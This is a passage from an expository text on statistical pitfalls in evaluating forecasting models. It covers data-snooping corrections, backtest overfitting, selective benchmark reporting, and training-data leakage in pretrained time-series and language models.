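Subtracting d(k) in step 3 makes every model as good as the benchmark on average, so V* shows what luck alone can produce. The analyst does not have to refit the models to the resampled data, at least when fitting and scoring both use squared error.

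White applied the Reality Check to forecasts of daily returns on the S&P 500 share index. He used every combination of three from 29 technical indicators, which gave 3,654 regressions, to forecast returns on 758 days between 1991 and 1994. The best regression had a root-mean-square error 0.6 percent below that of the benchmark, a regression with only a constant. Its p-value was 0.107 when it was tested as if it were the only model, which White describes as borderline. The p-value rose to 0.367 with the Reality Check, which took the whole search into account.

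About four independent tests would have raised the p-value by that much. The 3,654 regressions shared their indicators and made similar forecasts, so they offered far fewer chances of a lucky result than 3,654 independent tests would have.

The correction works only if the analyst includes every model tried. In *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, Sullivan, Timmermann and White expanded an earlier study of 26 trading rules to a much larger set, to adjust for all the rules from which the 26 might have come. They tested the larger set on 100 years of daily data for the Dow Jones index. White's method also lets researchers continue each other's searches, one model at a time, by sharing V, the V* values and the resampled dates.

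The Reality Check gives a p-value for the winner but does not correct its estimated loss, which still requires separate test data.

### Hansen's test of superior predictive ability

Adding bad models to the list can stop the Reality Check from detecting a good one. Suppose one model beats the benchmark by 5 on average, with a standard error of 2. Tested alone, it has a p-value of about 0.6 percent. Adding a second model that is worse than the benchmark by 30, with a standard error of 12, raises the p-value to 34 percent. This happens because Step 3 of the Reality Check treats the second model as if it were equal to the benchmark, and its large noise then produces gains above 5 in about a third of the resampled periods.

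*Asymptotic Tests of Composite Hypotheses* (Hansen, 2003) identifies the two causes of this problem. The Reality Check assumes that every model is as good as the benchmark, which is the case least favourable to finding an improvement, and it does not adjust for differences in noise between models.

Hansen's test keeps White's null hypothesis but divides each average differential by its standard error and takes the largest ratio, or zero if every ratio is negative. It also keeps models far below the benchmark below it in the resampling. The usual cutoff for this is √(2 log log n) standard errors, which is 1.52 for 24 months. The hopeless model is 2.5 standard errors below the benchmark, so it stays there and almost never has the largest ratio, and the p-value returns to about 0.6 percent.

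The cutoff relies on large-sample theory, and with 24 months the standard errors themselves are uncertain.

*Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026) used Hansen's test to evaluate large pretrained forecasting models. The statistic was 0 and the p-value was 1, which happens when no model tested has a lower average loss than the benchmark.

### Reporting several models

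An analyst without a natural benchmark can use Hansen, Lunde and Nason's model confidence set. The procedure starts with all the models and uses the block bootstrap to test the null hypothesis that they have equal expected loss. If the test rejects equality, the analyst removes the model with the worst standardised loss and repeats the test on the rest until it no longer rejects. The remaining models form the confidence set. In large samples, a 95 percent confidence set contains the best model at least 95 percent of the time.

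With little data, the set will usually be too large to be very useful. Over 24 months, the typical test statistic for the naive forecast against the true sales rule was only 0.8, so both would normally stay in the set. That correctly reflects the weak evidence, but the wholesaler would still have to choose between them on other grounds, such as cost.

False-discovery control suits an analyst who wants a list of promising models. Each model has its own null hypothesis, that it is no better than the benchmark. In the Benjamini-Hochberg method, the analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times q/m, where q is the acceptable share of false discoveries. Every model up to and including that rank goes on the list.

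Suppose the five smallest p-values among 20 models are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.012 and 0.030. With q at 10 percent, the limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the first four models are selected. Dividing a 5 percent level by 20 would give a limit of 0.0025 and select only the first.

On average, no more than 10 percent of the models on such a list should be false discoveries, but this guarantees nothing about the model at the top. White considered controlling the average rate of errors in this way but chose the stricter approach because the aim was to select and use the apparent best model. The basic method also assumes that the p-values are independent or positively related in a certain way. A version that allows any dependence divides q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 3.6 for 20 models. In the example, this version would leave one model on the list.

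### Corrections for trading rules

Traders can generate thousands of rules cheaply, and they usually compare them by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. Bailey, Borwein, López de Prado and Zhu proposed estimating the *probability of backtest overfitting*, meaning how often the rule that wins on one half of the data falls below the median on the other half:

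1. Divide the returns of all the rules into an even number of time blocks, such as 16.
2. Choose eight blocks and find the rule with the highest Sharpe ratio in them.
3. Rank that rule among all the rules on the other eight blocks.
4. Repeat for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks from 16.
5. Report the share of cases in which the winner ranked below the median.

The method has no formal null hypothesis, but the share would be about 50 percent if the rankings in the two halves were unrelated. A low share means that the ranking is repeatable within this history, though the winner could still lose money, just consistently less than the other rules. Adding obviously bad rules lowers the share, because the winner can then easily beat the median. The method can also fail to detect that a rule has recently stopped working, because the halves mix early and late blocks.

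The *deflated Sharpe ratio*, from Bailey and López de Prado, compares the winning rule's Sharpe ratio with the best one expected from luck, under the null hypothesis that every rule has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Suppose a trader tries 100 independent rules on 60 months of normally distributed returns. A useless rule's estimated monthly Sharpe ratio has a standard deviation of about 1/√60, or 0.129, so the best of the 100 should reach about 2.51 × 0.129 = 0.32. Multiplying by √12 gives an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.12, which many traders would consider good.

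The deflated ratio is the probability

Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g × SR + (κ − 1)/4 × SR²)]

where SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio, SR₀ is the expected best result from luck and T is the number of returns. The skewness g and kurtosis κ of the returns adjust for their shape; normal returns have g = 0 and κ = 3. If the winner's annual Sharpe ratio is 1.5, or 0.43 a month, the result is 79 percent, well short of the usual 95 percent. Without the allowance for 100 trials, it would have been above 99.9 percent.

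The weak point is the number of independent trials, which the trader has to estimate and has an incentive to make small. If the 100 rules were so similar that they amounted to ten independent ones, the same Sharpe ratio would give 96 percent.

### Do tests on later data protect against data mining?

Economists often find that a predictor is significant in a test on the full sample but not in a test on later data. Inoue and Kilian reject the usual interpretation that the full-sample result came from *data mining*, a search over many models that the significance test does not take into account. Out-of-sample tests are open to the same search, because a researcher who has seen the result of a walk-forward test can try another predictor and run the test again.

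They also argue that useless predictors do not by themselves make a full-sample test unreliable, because its critical values already allow for the number of predictors. If researchers search over models, both kinds of test need higher critical values. After that adjustment, the choice between them depends on how well each detects a real relationship.

Inoue and Kilian compared the tests by simulation, starting the test period at points from 30 to 70 percent of the way through the sample. With one candidate predictor, the full-sample tests always detected a real relationship more often than the out-of-sample tests. They then added a useless second candidate and adjusted the critical values to account for the search. The full-sample test still did best when the direction of the effect was specified. When it wasn't, the full-sample test beat tests with a single split, but walk-forward tests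 were sometimes better.

These results apply to large samples and stable linear relationships, and they concern only whether a relationship exists. Inoue and Kilian accept that out-of-sample tests may suit real-time forecasting problems.

In a 2015 comment, Hansen and Timmermann defend part of the usual view. If a regression has k useless predictors, its sum of squared errors on its training data is on average lower than the true model's by k times the shock variance. On a new sample of the same size, it is on average higher by the same amount, because the estimated coefficients add noise. A complex model is therefore at a disadvantage in an out-of-sample test and needs a lot of luck to beat a simple benchmark.

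They measured how much searching it takes to overcome this handicap, using 50 observations and models with four useless predictors. They counted a false success whenever a model beat the benchmark by more than a fixed margin, set so that a single model would do so 5 percent of the time in-sample. Out of sample, the false success rate reached 5 percent only when the search covered all 4,845 ways of choosing four predictors from a pool of 20. With a pool of 25, the in-sample search produced a false success more than 70 percent of the time.

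The two sides disagree less than it seems. The protection in Hansen and Timmermann's example comes from the handicap on complex models, and they say it weakens if the test compensates larger models for their complexity, as some tests do. The handicap also gives little protection when the candidates are equally complex, because it affects them all equally. An analyst who compares 20 neural networks of similar size on one test period still faces the full bias from picking the best of 20.

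Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting both in-sample and out-of-sample results. A model that does well out of sample but poorly in sample is more likely to have been lucky.

### Choosing the datasets

Researchers can also make a method look good by choosing which datasets to report. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) demonstrates this for classification, the task of labelling whole series. It uses a deliberately poor method that deletes the first quarter of every series before comparing them. The method beat the baseline on all 20 chosen datasets, but the results on the full archive showed that it was a bad idea. A reader who saw only the 20 results could not tell whether the researchers chose the datasets before or after seeing the results.

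The same trick works with real forecasting models. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, tested five well-known models on 14 datasets. DLinear is a simple linear model, TimeMixer combines patterns at several time scales, and the other three are transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. From their published mean squared errors, one can find four datasets on which any of the five has the lowest average error:

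| Datasets reported | Apparent winner | Lead over the runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| ETTm2, Electricity, AustraliaRainfall, KDDCup2018 | DLinear | 2.9% |
| ETTh1, ETTm1, Weather, PedestrianCounts | PatchTST | 3.1% |
| ETTh2, BenzeneConcentration, KDDCup2018, PedestrianCounts | TimeMixer | 3.3% |
| Weather, Exchange, TDBrain, BeijingAir | TimeXer | 0.9% |
| MotorImagery, BeijingAir, Exchange, Weather | iTransformer | 38% |

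iTransformer's large lead in the last row comes almost entirely from MotorImagery. Over all 14 datasets, its average error was 0.57, compared with 0.71 to 0.80 for DLinear, PatchTST and TimeXer. Without MotorImagery, all four models averaged between 0.48 and 0.51.

Grouping datasets can change the result as much as dropping them. Brigato and colleagues note that the paper introducing iTransformer averaged four similar datasets into one, which raised the model's share of wins from 33 to 71 percent. The datasets' similarity was still a reasonable argument for averaging them.

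### Auditing the claimed gains

The papers that introduced PatchTST, TimeMixer and TimeXer reported that their models had the lowest mean squared error in more than 80 percent of comparisons. Brigato and colleagues checked such claims by training over 3,500 networks. They gave every model up to 40 tuning trials on each dataset, picked the settings by validation error and repeated the final training three times. The five models' average ranks by mean squared error ranged only from 2.93 to 3.21, and equally good models would each average 3.

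Small changes to the evaluation also changed which model won. On six of the datasets, Brigato and colleagues removed one of the four forecast horizons at a time. TimeXer won when they removed the 96-step or 192-step horizon, DLinear won when they removed the 336-step horizon, and iTransformer won when they removed the 720-step horizon.

Uneven tuning explains some of the earlier claims. For 96-step forecasts on the Weather dataset, tuning reduced DLinear's error by about 15 percent, from 0.198 to 0.168. Earlier comparisons had often fixed every model's input at 96 time steps, although DLinear's developers had warned that it needs at least 336. *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (2025) also criticises the common 96-step input for making comparisons unfair.

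Brigato and colleagues then combined two of the existing models into a new one, iPatch. It had the best average rank of the six models, but a Friedman test, which checks whether average ranks differ by more than expected by chance, gave a p-value of 0.95. This result doesn't support a claim that iPatch is the best, although the test could have missed a modest difference because there were only 14 datasets, four of them closely related.

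They claim that iPatch is significantly better than iTransformer, because it won on 11 of the 14 datasets. This evidence is weaker than they suggest. If the models were equally good, there would be a 5.7 percent chance that one of the two would win at least 11 times, and this was the most lopsided of 15 pairwise comparisons. The result would be more convincing if they had planned this comparison in advance, which is plausible because iPatch is a modified iTransformer.

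*There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the audit, covers eight models and about 5,000 networks. It again finds that small changes in the set-up overturn the claimed progress.

Even after a fair search, researchers can credit the wrong part of a model for its accuracy. In *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2025) examined the choice between sharing all of a model's coefficients across series and making some specific to each series, which papers often leave unstated. On the Electricity dataset, adding series-specific coefficients reduced a plain transformer's mean squared error from 0.151 to 0.136, and TimeMixer's from 0.180 to 0.151.

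The transformer beats TimeMixer both when the two models have series-specific coefficients and when neither does. But TimeMixer normally has them, and a transformer without them would only tie with it, at 0.151. The coefficients do not always help, and on the Traffic dataset they raised the transformer's error from 0.392 to 0.417. A researcher who tried both versions of a new model on each dataset, but only one version of its rivals, would therefore have another hidden way to pick the best result.

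## Pretrained models that have already seen the test period

An analyst who fixes the test period in advance and counts every model tried can still overestimate the accuracy of a pretrained model. The developers of such a model fit its coefficients to a large body of other data before the analyst obtains it, and that data may include information from the test period. Time-series foundation models such as Chronos and TimesFM are trained on many numerical series and can then forecast a new one without further fitting. Large language models are trained on text, and researchers now use them to forecast events, share prices and economic data.

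A backtest of a pretrained model has to account for both the date of the last input and the *training cutoff*, the latest date that the model's training data cover. Suppose the wholesaler gives a pretrained model the sales up to December 2023 and scores its forecasts for 2024 and 2025. No input is later than the forecast origin, but if the training data run to June 2025, the model may have been trained on information about 18 of the 24 test months. Walk-forward validation does not solve this problem, because moving the origin changes the inputs but not the model's coefficients.

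### Test series in the training data

The simplest leak occurs when the training data include the test series itself. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the datasets behind 22 published models. Of the 401 datasets they found, only 6 percent had never been used to train or fine-tune any model. Lag-Llama's training data, for example, include a set of Australian electricity demand series that the developers of Chronos and TimesFM used to test forecasts of unseen data. A comparison of all three models on that set would favour Lag-Llama.

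Such overlaps are hard to find because repositories rename, rescale and resample the data. Meyer and colleagues found one electricity dataset listed as "Electricity" in two collections and as "ECL" in a third. *It's TIME* (2026) adds that a leaked series is harder to recognise by eye than a leaked text, because numbers have no obvious meaning.

Training on a series does not always give a model a large advantage in forecasting it. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, compared Chronos forecasts for two groups of US rain gauges over the same years. They matched the first group's records value by value to the Chronos training files. The second group's records did not appear in the list of training datasets. Their loss measure, cross-entropy, is high when a model assigns a low probability to the actual outcome.

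Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges in its training data than on the others, apparently because their rainfall was harder to forecast. After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues estimated that training on a gauge could have reduced the loss by at most about 5 to 6 percent. However, the study could reliably detect only a gap of 11.5 percent or more. It also doesn't account for anything Chronos learned from neighbouring gauges, which could have helped it on both groups.

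Yang and colleagues estimate that Chronos's training covered each day of these records only about once, which is probably one reason the effect was small. When they planted exact copies of other rainfall records in further training, a small version of Chronos needed 20 exposures before its forecasts of those records improved detectably. A larger version needed eight to ten. Moirai, another foundation model, showed no effect after 320 exposures, while TimesFM also benefited from near-copies and blends of the test series. The result for Chronos and rainfall therefore may not apply to other models. An earlier study retrained Moirai without its benchmark's training data and found that the original version had scored better on most of the affected datasets.

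### Other series from the same dates

Even when the test series is excluded from training, a model can learn about the events that shaped it from other series. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz in which two models forecast metro ridership in Madrid without having trained on any metro data. One model trained on bus, road and train data that stopped before the test period, and the other trained on the same series extended through the test period. The second model's mean absolute error was 248, which was 43 percent lower than the first model's 439.

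Nearly all the Madrid training series were closely related to the metro, so Meyer and colleagues tried a harder case. They trained a small neural network on 484 series, seven of them stock indices from countries such as Germany, Japan and Brazil, and used it to forecast the US S&P 500 index in 2020. In one version the data for the seven indices ended in December 2019, and in the other they ran through 2020 and included the pandemic crash. Up to 1 May, the version with the later data had an average error of about 190 index points, compared with 217 for the other, and it did better in eight of ten training runs. After that date the two versions had almost equal errors, which suggests that the advantage came from training on the same crash in other countries' indices and not from having more data.

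### Language models that recall the outcome

A language model can learn an outcome directly from news reports and later commentary. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave Llama 2 the text of companies' conference calls with investors from September to November 2019 and prompted it to list each company's risks for 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not yet exist at the time of the calls, appeared in 6.8 percent of the answers.

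They also tested events that nobody should be able to predict. They gave a language model only the biographies of candidates in US House elections decided by margins of 0.5 to 2 percent, and it picked the winners with 70 to 80 percent accuracy. A forecaster who didn't already know the results should have done little better than a coin toss.

Instructing the model to ignore later information did not keep that information out of its forecasts. Removing names and dates was also unreliable. In Sarkar and Vafa's tests, language models identified 70 percent of the companies from passages with the name removed, and their guesses of the year correlated at 0.79 with the true year. Masking can also remove information a forecaster legitimately needs. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) reports that, when language models judged the tone of earnings calls, this loss did more damage than the bias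 that masking was meant to prevent.

### Search results and questions that give away the answer

Many forecasting systems let a language model search the web but restrict the results to pages from before the forecast origin. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that these restrictions often fail. A search for the Japanese organisation Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January to September 2024, returned a page dated 14 January that highlighted its Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee did not announce until October. Websites can update a page without changing its date, and current comments or sidebars can appear beside an old article.

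Even correctly dated pages can hint at later events, because today's search engine selects and ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently showed the city's virology institute, which became internationally known only during the pandemic. Paleka and colleagues suggest searching a dated archive with a simple word-matching method or an older ranking model, though this may find fewer useful pages.

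The choice of questions can leak the answer even without a search tool. Suppose a researcher in 2025 collects questions from 2021 whose answers are known by then. One is whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known by 2025 only if it was "no". A model that can work out when the test takes place can deduce this without any forecasting skill.

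Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published set, which resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, had resolved early in this way. In another set, at least 10 percent were trivial for the same reason. Researchers can fix this by keeping only questions for which they could by now have verified every possible answer.

Writing questions from later news reports creates a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have asked that beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. On one set of questions written this way, even weak classifiers used such clues to reach more than 80 percent accuracy. Paleka and colleagues argue that these flaws make published results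 hard to trust, but do not claim to have proved that they inflated any of them.

### When later training data make forecasts worse

All these leaks give a model information it should not have, but that information does not always improve its forecasts. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three small Chronos models and two small TimesFM models. Other researchers had trained a separate version of each model from scratch for every year, using daily share returns up to the end of that year. Chen and colleagues used these versions to forecast the equity premium in the United States and 13 other countries from 2001 onwards, at horizons of one, three, six and twelve months.

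For a forecast that starts in 2010, the correct version of a model is the one trained on data through 2009. The study compared it with the versions trained on data through 2010, 2011 and 2012, and gave all four the same past returns. Five models and four horizons make 20 comparisons for each market.

The later versions had a higher mean squared error than the correct versions in 18 of the 20 US comparisons. The median difference was 5.94 percent of the error of a benchmark that forecasts the average of past returns. In the other countries, the correct version had the lower error in all 20 comparisons, based on the median across the 13 markets. The versions trained up to the end of 2023, whose training data covered almost the whole test period, did worse than the correct versions in 17 of the 20 US comparisons.

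The correct Chronos versions beat the benchmark at every horizon in the US, so the later versions lost real accuracy. Six months ahead, the correct version of the smallest Chronos model had an error 17.4 percent lower than the benchmark's, while the later versions had errors 4.9 to 12.8 percent lower. The TimesFM results at one month are less informative, because even the correct versions did worse than the benchmark.

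Each new version normally adds a year of training data, so Chen and colleagues also compared two successive one-year updates. Moving from a version a year too old to the correct one reduced the US error, measured as a percentage of the benchmark's error, by 0.72 points on average. Moving from the correct version to the next one, which had seen the year being forecast, raised it by 5.65 points. The gap between the two updates is large but uncertain, because only three of the five models showed a gap in that direction, and grouping the results by model gives a t-statistic of −1.21, well short of significance. The 20 comparisons are also far from independent, since they all use the same five models and the same US returns.

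Investors would also have been worse off using the later versions in most cases. Chen and colleagues measured this by the certainty-equivalent return, the riskless return an investor would accept in place of the strategy. In the US, this return was lower with the later versions for three of the five models. The median difference was a loss of 1.77 percentage points a year, but none of the five differences was statistically significant. In the other countries, the return was lower with the later versions in 56 of 65 comparisons.

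The results depended on the models' training data. The table shows the median effect of using later versions, as a percentage of the benchmark's error. Positive numbers mean the later versions were more accurate.

| Training data | US market | Comparisons favouring later versions | 13 other markets | Comparisons favouring later versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US shares | −5.94 | 2 of 20 | −5.19 | 0 of 20 |
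| Shares worldwide | +1.37 | 12 of 20 | −0.16 | 9 of 20 |
| Shares worldwide and return factors | −3.64 | 7 of 20 | +0.35 | 11 of 20 |

Among the correct versions, the US-trained ones were the most accurate in 16 of the 20 US comparisons. The later worldwide versions were therefore compared with a less accurate forecast, so the positive figure for worldwide training does not mean that those models forecast better overall.

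Some algebra shows how knowing more can lead to larger errors. Let e be the error of the correct version's forecast, and D the amount by which a later version changes that forecast. The new error is e − D, so the reduction in squared error is

e² − (e − D)² = 2eD − D²

Suppose the wholesaler's sales turn out to be 205 and the first forecast was 200, so e is 5. Raising the forecast by 4 cuts the squared error from 25 to 1, while lowering it by 4 increases it to 81. If both changes were equally likely, the squared error would rise by 16 on average, which is D². A change therefore reduces the squared error on average only if it points in the right direction often enough to offset D².

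In the US tests, the typical change in the forecasts was 27 percent as large as the error it needed to correct. To avoid reducing accuracy, the changes needed a correlation of about 0.14 with those errors, but the correlation was −0.01. Random differences between training runs do not explain this, because they should affect all versions equally, and using a version that was a year too old changed the forecasts by about as much but left accuracy roughly the same. Chen and colleagues suggest that patterns from later years may suit earlier markets less well, but they cannot isolate the effect of the added data because each version was trained separately.

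### Why leakage inflates some scores and not others

Tests with news headlines give the opposite result. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve language models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, and used them to classify 61,290 headlines as good or bad for a company's share price. When the previous year's model rated each headline, a rise of one standard deviation in the rating went with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, the figure was 0.330 points. The Sharpe ratio of a trading strategy based on the ratings rose from 3.20 to 3.65.

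Part of that increase could come from the 2024 model being slightly better at language tasks in general. Yan and colleagues consider this unlikely because every model had the same amount of training and the correctly dated versions of another model family performed steadily after 2014.

The two studies differ in how easily a model could recall outcomes from its training data. A headline usually names the company and describes an event, and the training text may report what the share price did next. The models that Chen and colleagues tested received only a list of past monthly returns, so they would have had to recognise the month from those numbers to use a memorised outcome. They had also trained on daily returns of individual companies, not the monthly market returns they were forecasting. Training on later data could change the general patterns they learned without letting them recall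 what happened next.

The Madrid result also fits this explanation. Bus and train ridership closely followed metro ridership through the same weeks, so the overlapping data contained a pattern the model could use. Leakage inflates a score when the model can connect what it learned to the particular outcome in the test. An analyst who does not know whether the model can make that connection cannot reliably correct the score. A backtest that breaks the date rule is invalid even if the leak made the result worse.

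### Models trained only up to a stated date

The most direct remedy is to use a model whose training data end before the forecast origin. Yan and colleagues used only web pages that a crawler had saved by the cutoff date. Language models also need examples of how to follow instructions, which can contain later knowledge because people or newer models usually write them. The researchers therefore limited these examples to words from each year's own documents and a fixed list of connecting words.

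Some later knowledge may still have entered the training data, because current language models rated the documents and wrote the examples. Sarkar and Vafa warn that this kind of selection can leak information. If researchers train a model only on old news about companies that later survived, the choice of articles reveals which companies survived, even though every article is old.

Training text can have a start date as well as an end date. *NoLBERT* (2025) trains a language model only on text from 1976 to 1995, because the meanings of words change. "Running a program" once meant organising an event and later meant executing computer code, and a model trained on a century of text may confuse the two.

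The main limitation of the twelve yearly models is their size. Each has 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading language models. A backtest with them gives a fair estimate of their own accuracy, but is weak evidence of how accurate a much larger commercial model would be.

### Testing only after the cutoff

An analyst who wants to evaluate a particular model can instead score only outcomes from after its training cutoff. When several models are compared, Meyer and colleagues recommend using only test observations from after the latest cutoff among them. This rule also prevents leakage through related series, since none of the models can have trained on anything from the test period.

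Published cutoffs are not always exact. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o. But when Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents on 15 November. That answer could have been a guess, because newspapers in October were already discussing a November meeting. The model's release date is a safer limit, provided the developer does not later change the model or its standing instructions.

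A recent training cutoff leaves little data for testing: with a cutoff of June 2025, the wholesaler's series has only six later months. The average of six monthly squared errors has a standard deviation of about 23 when the true value is 40, and the typical Diebold–Mariano statistic for the naive forecast against the true rule would be only 0.4. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) makes a similar point about macroeconomic series, which provide too few outcomes to show whether a suspect model improves the forecasts. Testing on many series helps less than adding the same number of independent forecasts would, because the series all cover the same few months. Waiting provides more data, but by then a newer model may have replaced the one under test. Live benchmarks, which collect forecasts before the outcomes exist, also need time to accumulate results.

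Comparing accuracy before and after the cutoff can give a misleading measure of the leak, because the two periods can differ for other reasons. In the rainfall study, records from after the release of Chronos were easier to forecast than older ones, and the gap was about twice the difference that Yang and colleagues were trying to measure.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that the comparison can also indicate leakage where there is none. They scored five leading language models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the answers could be in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions than on the newer ones, which analysts usually take as a sign of leakage. This pattern can arise legitimately, because a model's training data is more informative about events shortly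 after its cutoff than about events a year later. Zhang and Stadie prove that an analyst who has only forecasts and outcomes cannot separate this effect from leakage, however many questions they collect.

### Checking for recall

A recall check tests whether the model can give the outcome without the information it is supposed to forecast from. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave a language model only a date and a company's name and ticker symbol, and asked it to answer "up", "down" or "don't know" for the share price. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99 percent. Kodak's shares rose roughly 318 percent that day, after the company announced a government loan to make drug ingredients.

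They then checked whether the model's forecasts from headlines were more accurate for the companies and dates it seemed to recall. On average, a one-step improvement in the model's rating of a headline went with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. A typical increase in recall added 0.067 points to that effect. For dates after the training cutoff, the recall measure fell almost to zero and the link between recall and accuracy was no longer significant, although the second result is weaker evidence because the period after the cutoff was short.

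A model can pass a recall check and still benefit from leakage. Zhang and Stadie calculate how much a partial memory reduces forecast error. Suppose a forecast made without leakage gives an event a probability of 0.4 and the event happens, for a squared error of 0.36. If a partial memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.7, the squared error falls to 0.09, which is three quarters of the reduction that perfect recall would bring.

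Measuring how much a model gains from having seen the outcomes requires a reference from outside the backtest. One method is to check for a sudden drop in accuracy at the model's training cutoff, since the benefit of legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memorised outcomes end at the cutoff. Another is to compare the model with a second one that cannot have seen the outcomes but whose knowledge ages in the same way. The result depends on which second model is used. With the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the estimated leak was 0.055 in squared error, while a better-matched model gave no significant leak.

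They tested the methods by training two copies of one language model on the same documents, but removing the outcomes from one copy's documents. Training on one document that stated the outcome reduced the squared error by about 0.01, and training on 64 such documents reduced it by 0.063. Among current commercial models, they found one clear jump, of 0.078, at the December 2025 cutoff of GPT-5.5. They also compared four leading models with others that had later cutoffs and found no significant jump at any model's own cutoff, but those tests could reliably detect only leaks of about 0.05 to 0.11 or more.

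## Fixing the evaluation before the results are known

Even when no future information leaks into a model, the evaluator's choices can determine which method performs best. Islam and Mohammed tested this on 67 months of data from the marketplace for technical services. The company's own forecast takes the value for the same month of the previous year and adjusts it for recent growth. It ranked second of 19 methods on the market total, but 23rd of 25 on 1,887 individual customers.

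The two tests used the same data, horizon and period, but also differed in the methods compared, the forecast origins and the error measure. Islam and Mohammed therefore reran both with the same 19 methods and eight origins, and the company's forecast still fell from second to 17th. They also ran a similar baseline on two public datasets.

| Test | Baseline's rank on the total | Baseline's rank on individual series |
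|---|---|---|
| Marketplace, original tests | 2 of 19 | 23 of 25 |
| Marketplace, same methods and origins | 2 of 19 | 17 of 19 |
| M5 retail data | 1 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| M5 with five pretrained models added | 2 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Australian tourism | 1 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

The ranking changes because the swings in individual customers' series, which reveal the differences between methods, largely cancel out in the total. In a typical month the total moved by 7 percent of its average level, while the median customer's series moved by 32 percent. The tourism series are smooth even individually, and only one of the six rivals was significantly better than the baseline on them, compared with all six on M5.

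Weighting customers by their volume of business raised the company's forecast only to 20th of 25, so the large number of small customers does not explain the result. Scoring prediction intervals instead of single-number forecasts also changed the order of the 25 methods. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.39, compared with 0.89 on M5.

Both authors work for Field Nation, which runs the marketplace and approved the publication. The main finding is unflattering to the company's forecast, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain it. A second finding is more favourable to the company's system, which chooses methods for each customer by past accuracy. The system closed 55 percent of the gap between the baseline and the best method in hindsight, though using one strong neural network wherever possible would have closed 52 percent. The customer data are private, so outsiders can repeat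 only the tests on public data.

A company that plans its total revenue needs the first ranking, and one that plans for each customer needs the second. But an evaluator who has seen both can report whichever one favors the method they prefer.

### A written protocol

The easiest safeguard is to write down the split dates, error measures, benchmarks and exclusions before running the models. Nicolaysen (2026), in *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines*, did this for forecasts of carbon emissions per unit of electricity in nine Nordic zones, up to 96 hours ahead. The study compared three pretrained models with Nicolaysen's two previously published baselines, a seasonal autoregression (SARIMA) and boosted trees.

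The protocol fixed two test periods. The first was 2025, with 361 daily origins, though some of the models might have seen data from that year in training. The second had 14 origins from 16 October 2026, the day after the newest model's release. The protocol excluded the first half of 2026 because an earlier version of the baselines had already been tested on it. For the second test, it also required Nicolaysen to report any difference below 2.989 percentage points as "not determined", whatever its p-value.

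| Method | Average percentage error, 2025 | Average percentage error, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SARIMA | 7.56 | 9.33 |
| Boosted trees | 7.35 | 9.22 |
| Timestral-5M | 6.25 | 8.42 |
| Timestral-209M | 6.21 | 8.01 |
| Chronos-2 | 6.40 | 8.49 |

In the second period, the pretrained models' errors rose by about 2 points and the baselines' errors rose by almost as much, so October was probably harder to forecast. The pretrained models' lead shrank by at most 0.39 points, and 14 origins are too few to tell whether it shrank because they lost an unfair advantage from leakage.

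In the second test, the pretrained models were ahead by 0.73 to 1.33 points. Four of the six comparisons had p-values below 0.05, but Nicolaysen followed the rule and reported all six as not determined. The threshold was somewhat strict, because it came from the difference between the two baselines, which varied more than the differences being tested. Recalculating it from the 2025 results for the pretrained models gives about 1.9 to 2.5 points, so all six comparisons would still have been reported as not determined.

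Nicolaysen recorded a digital fingerprint of the protocol and code in the Bitcoin blockchain. This proves that the files existed when the fingerprint was recorded, but not that nobody had already run the models. The outcomes for both periods were also known by then. A protocol can also lock in an unhelpful choice. In one zone, the series stayed at exactly 24 grams throughout the second period, so nearly every method had zero error there, but the zone still counted in the average.

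### Disclosure and released forecasts

A protocol does not prevent coding mistakes. Islam and Mohammed first found that the company's selection system did much worse than the baseline. But they had divided its errors by a smaller number than they used for the other methods, which inflated them, and correcting this reversed the result. Anyone with the forecasts, outcomes and code can find such a mistake by recalculating the scores.

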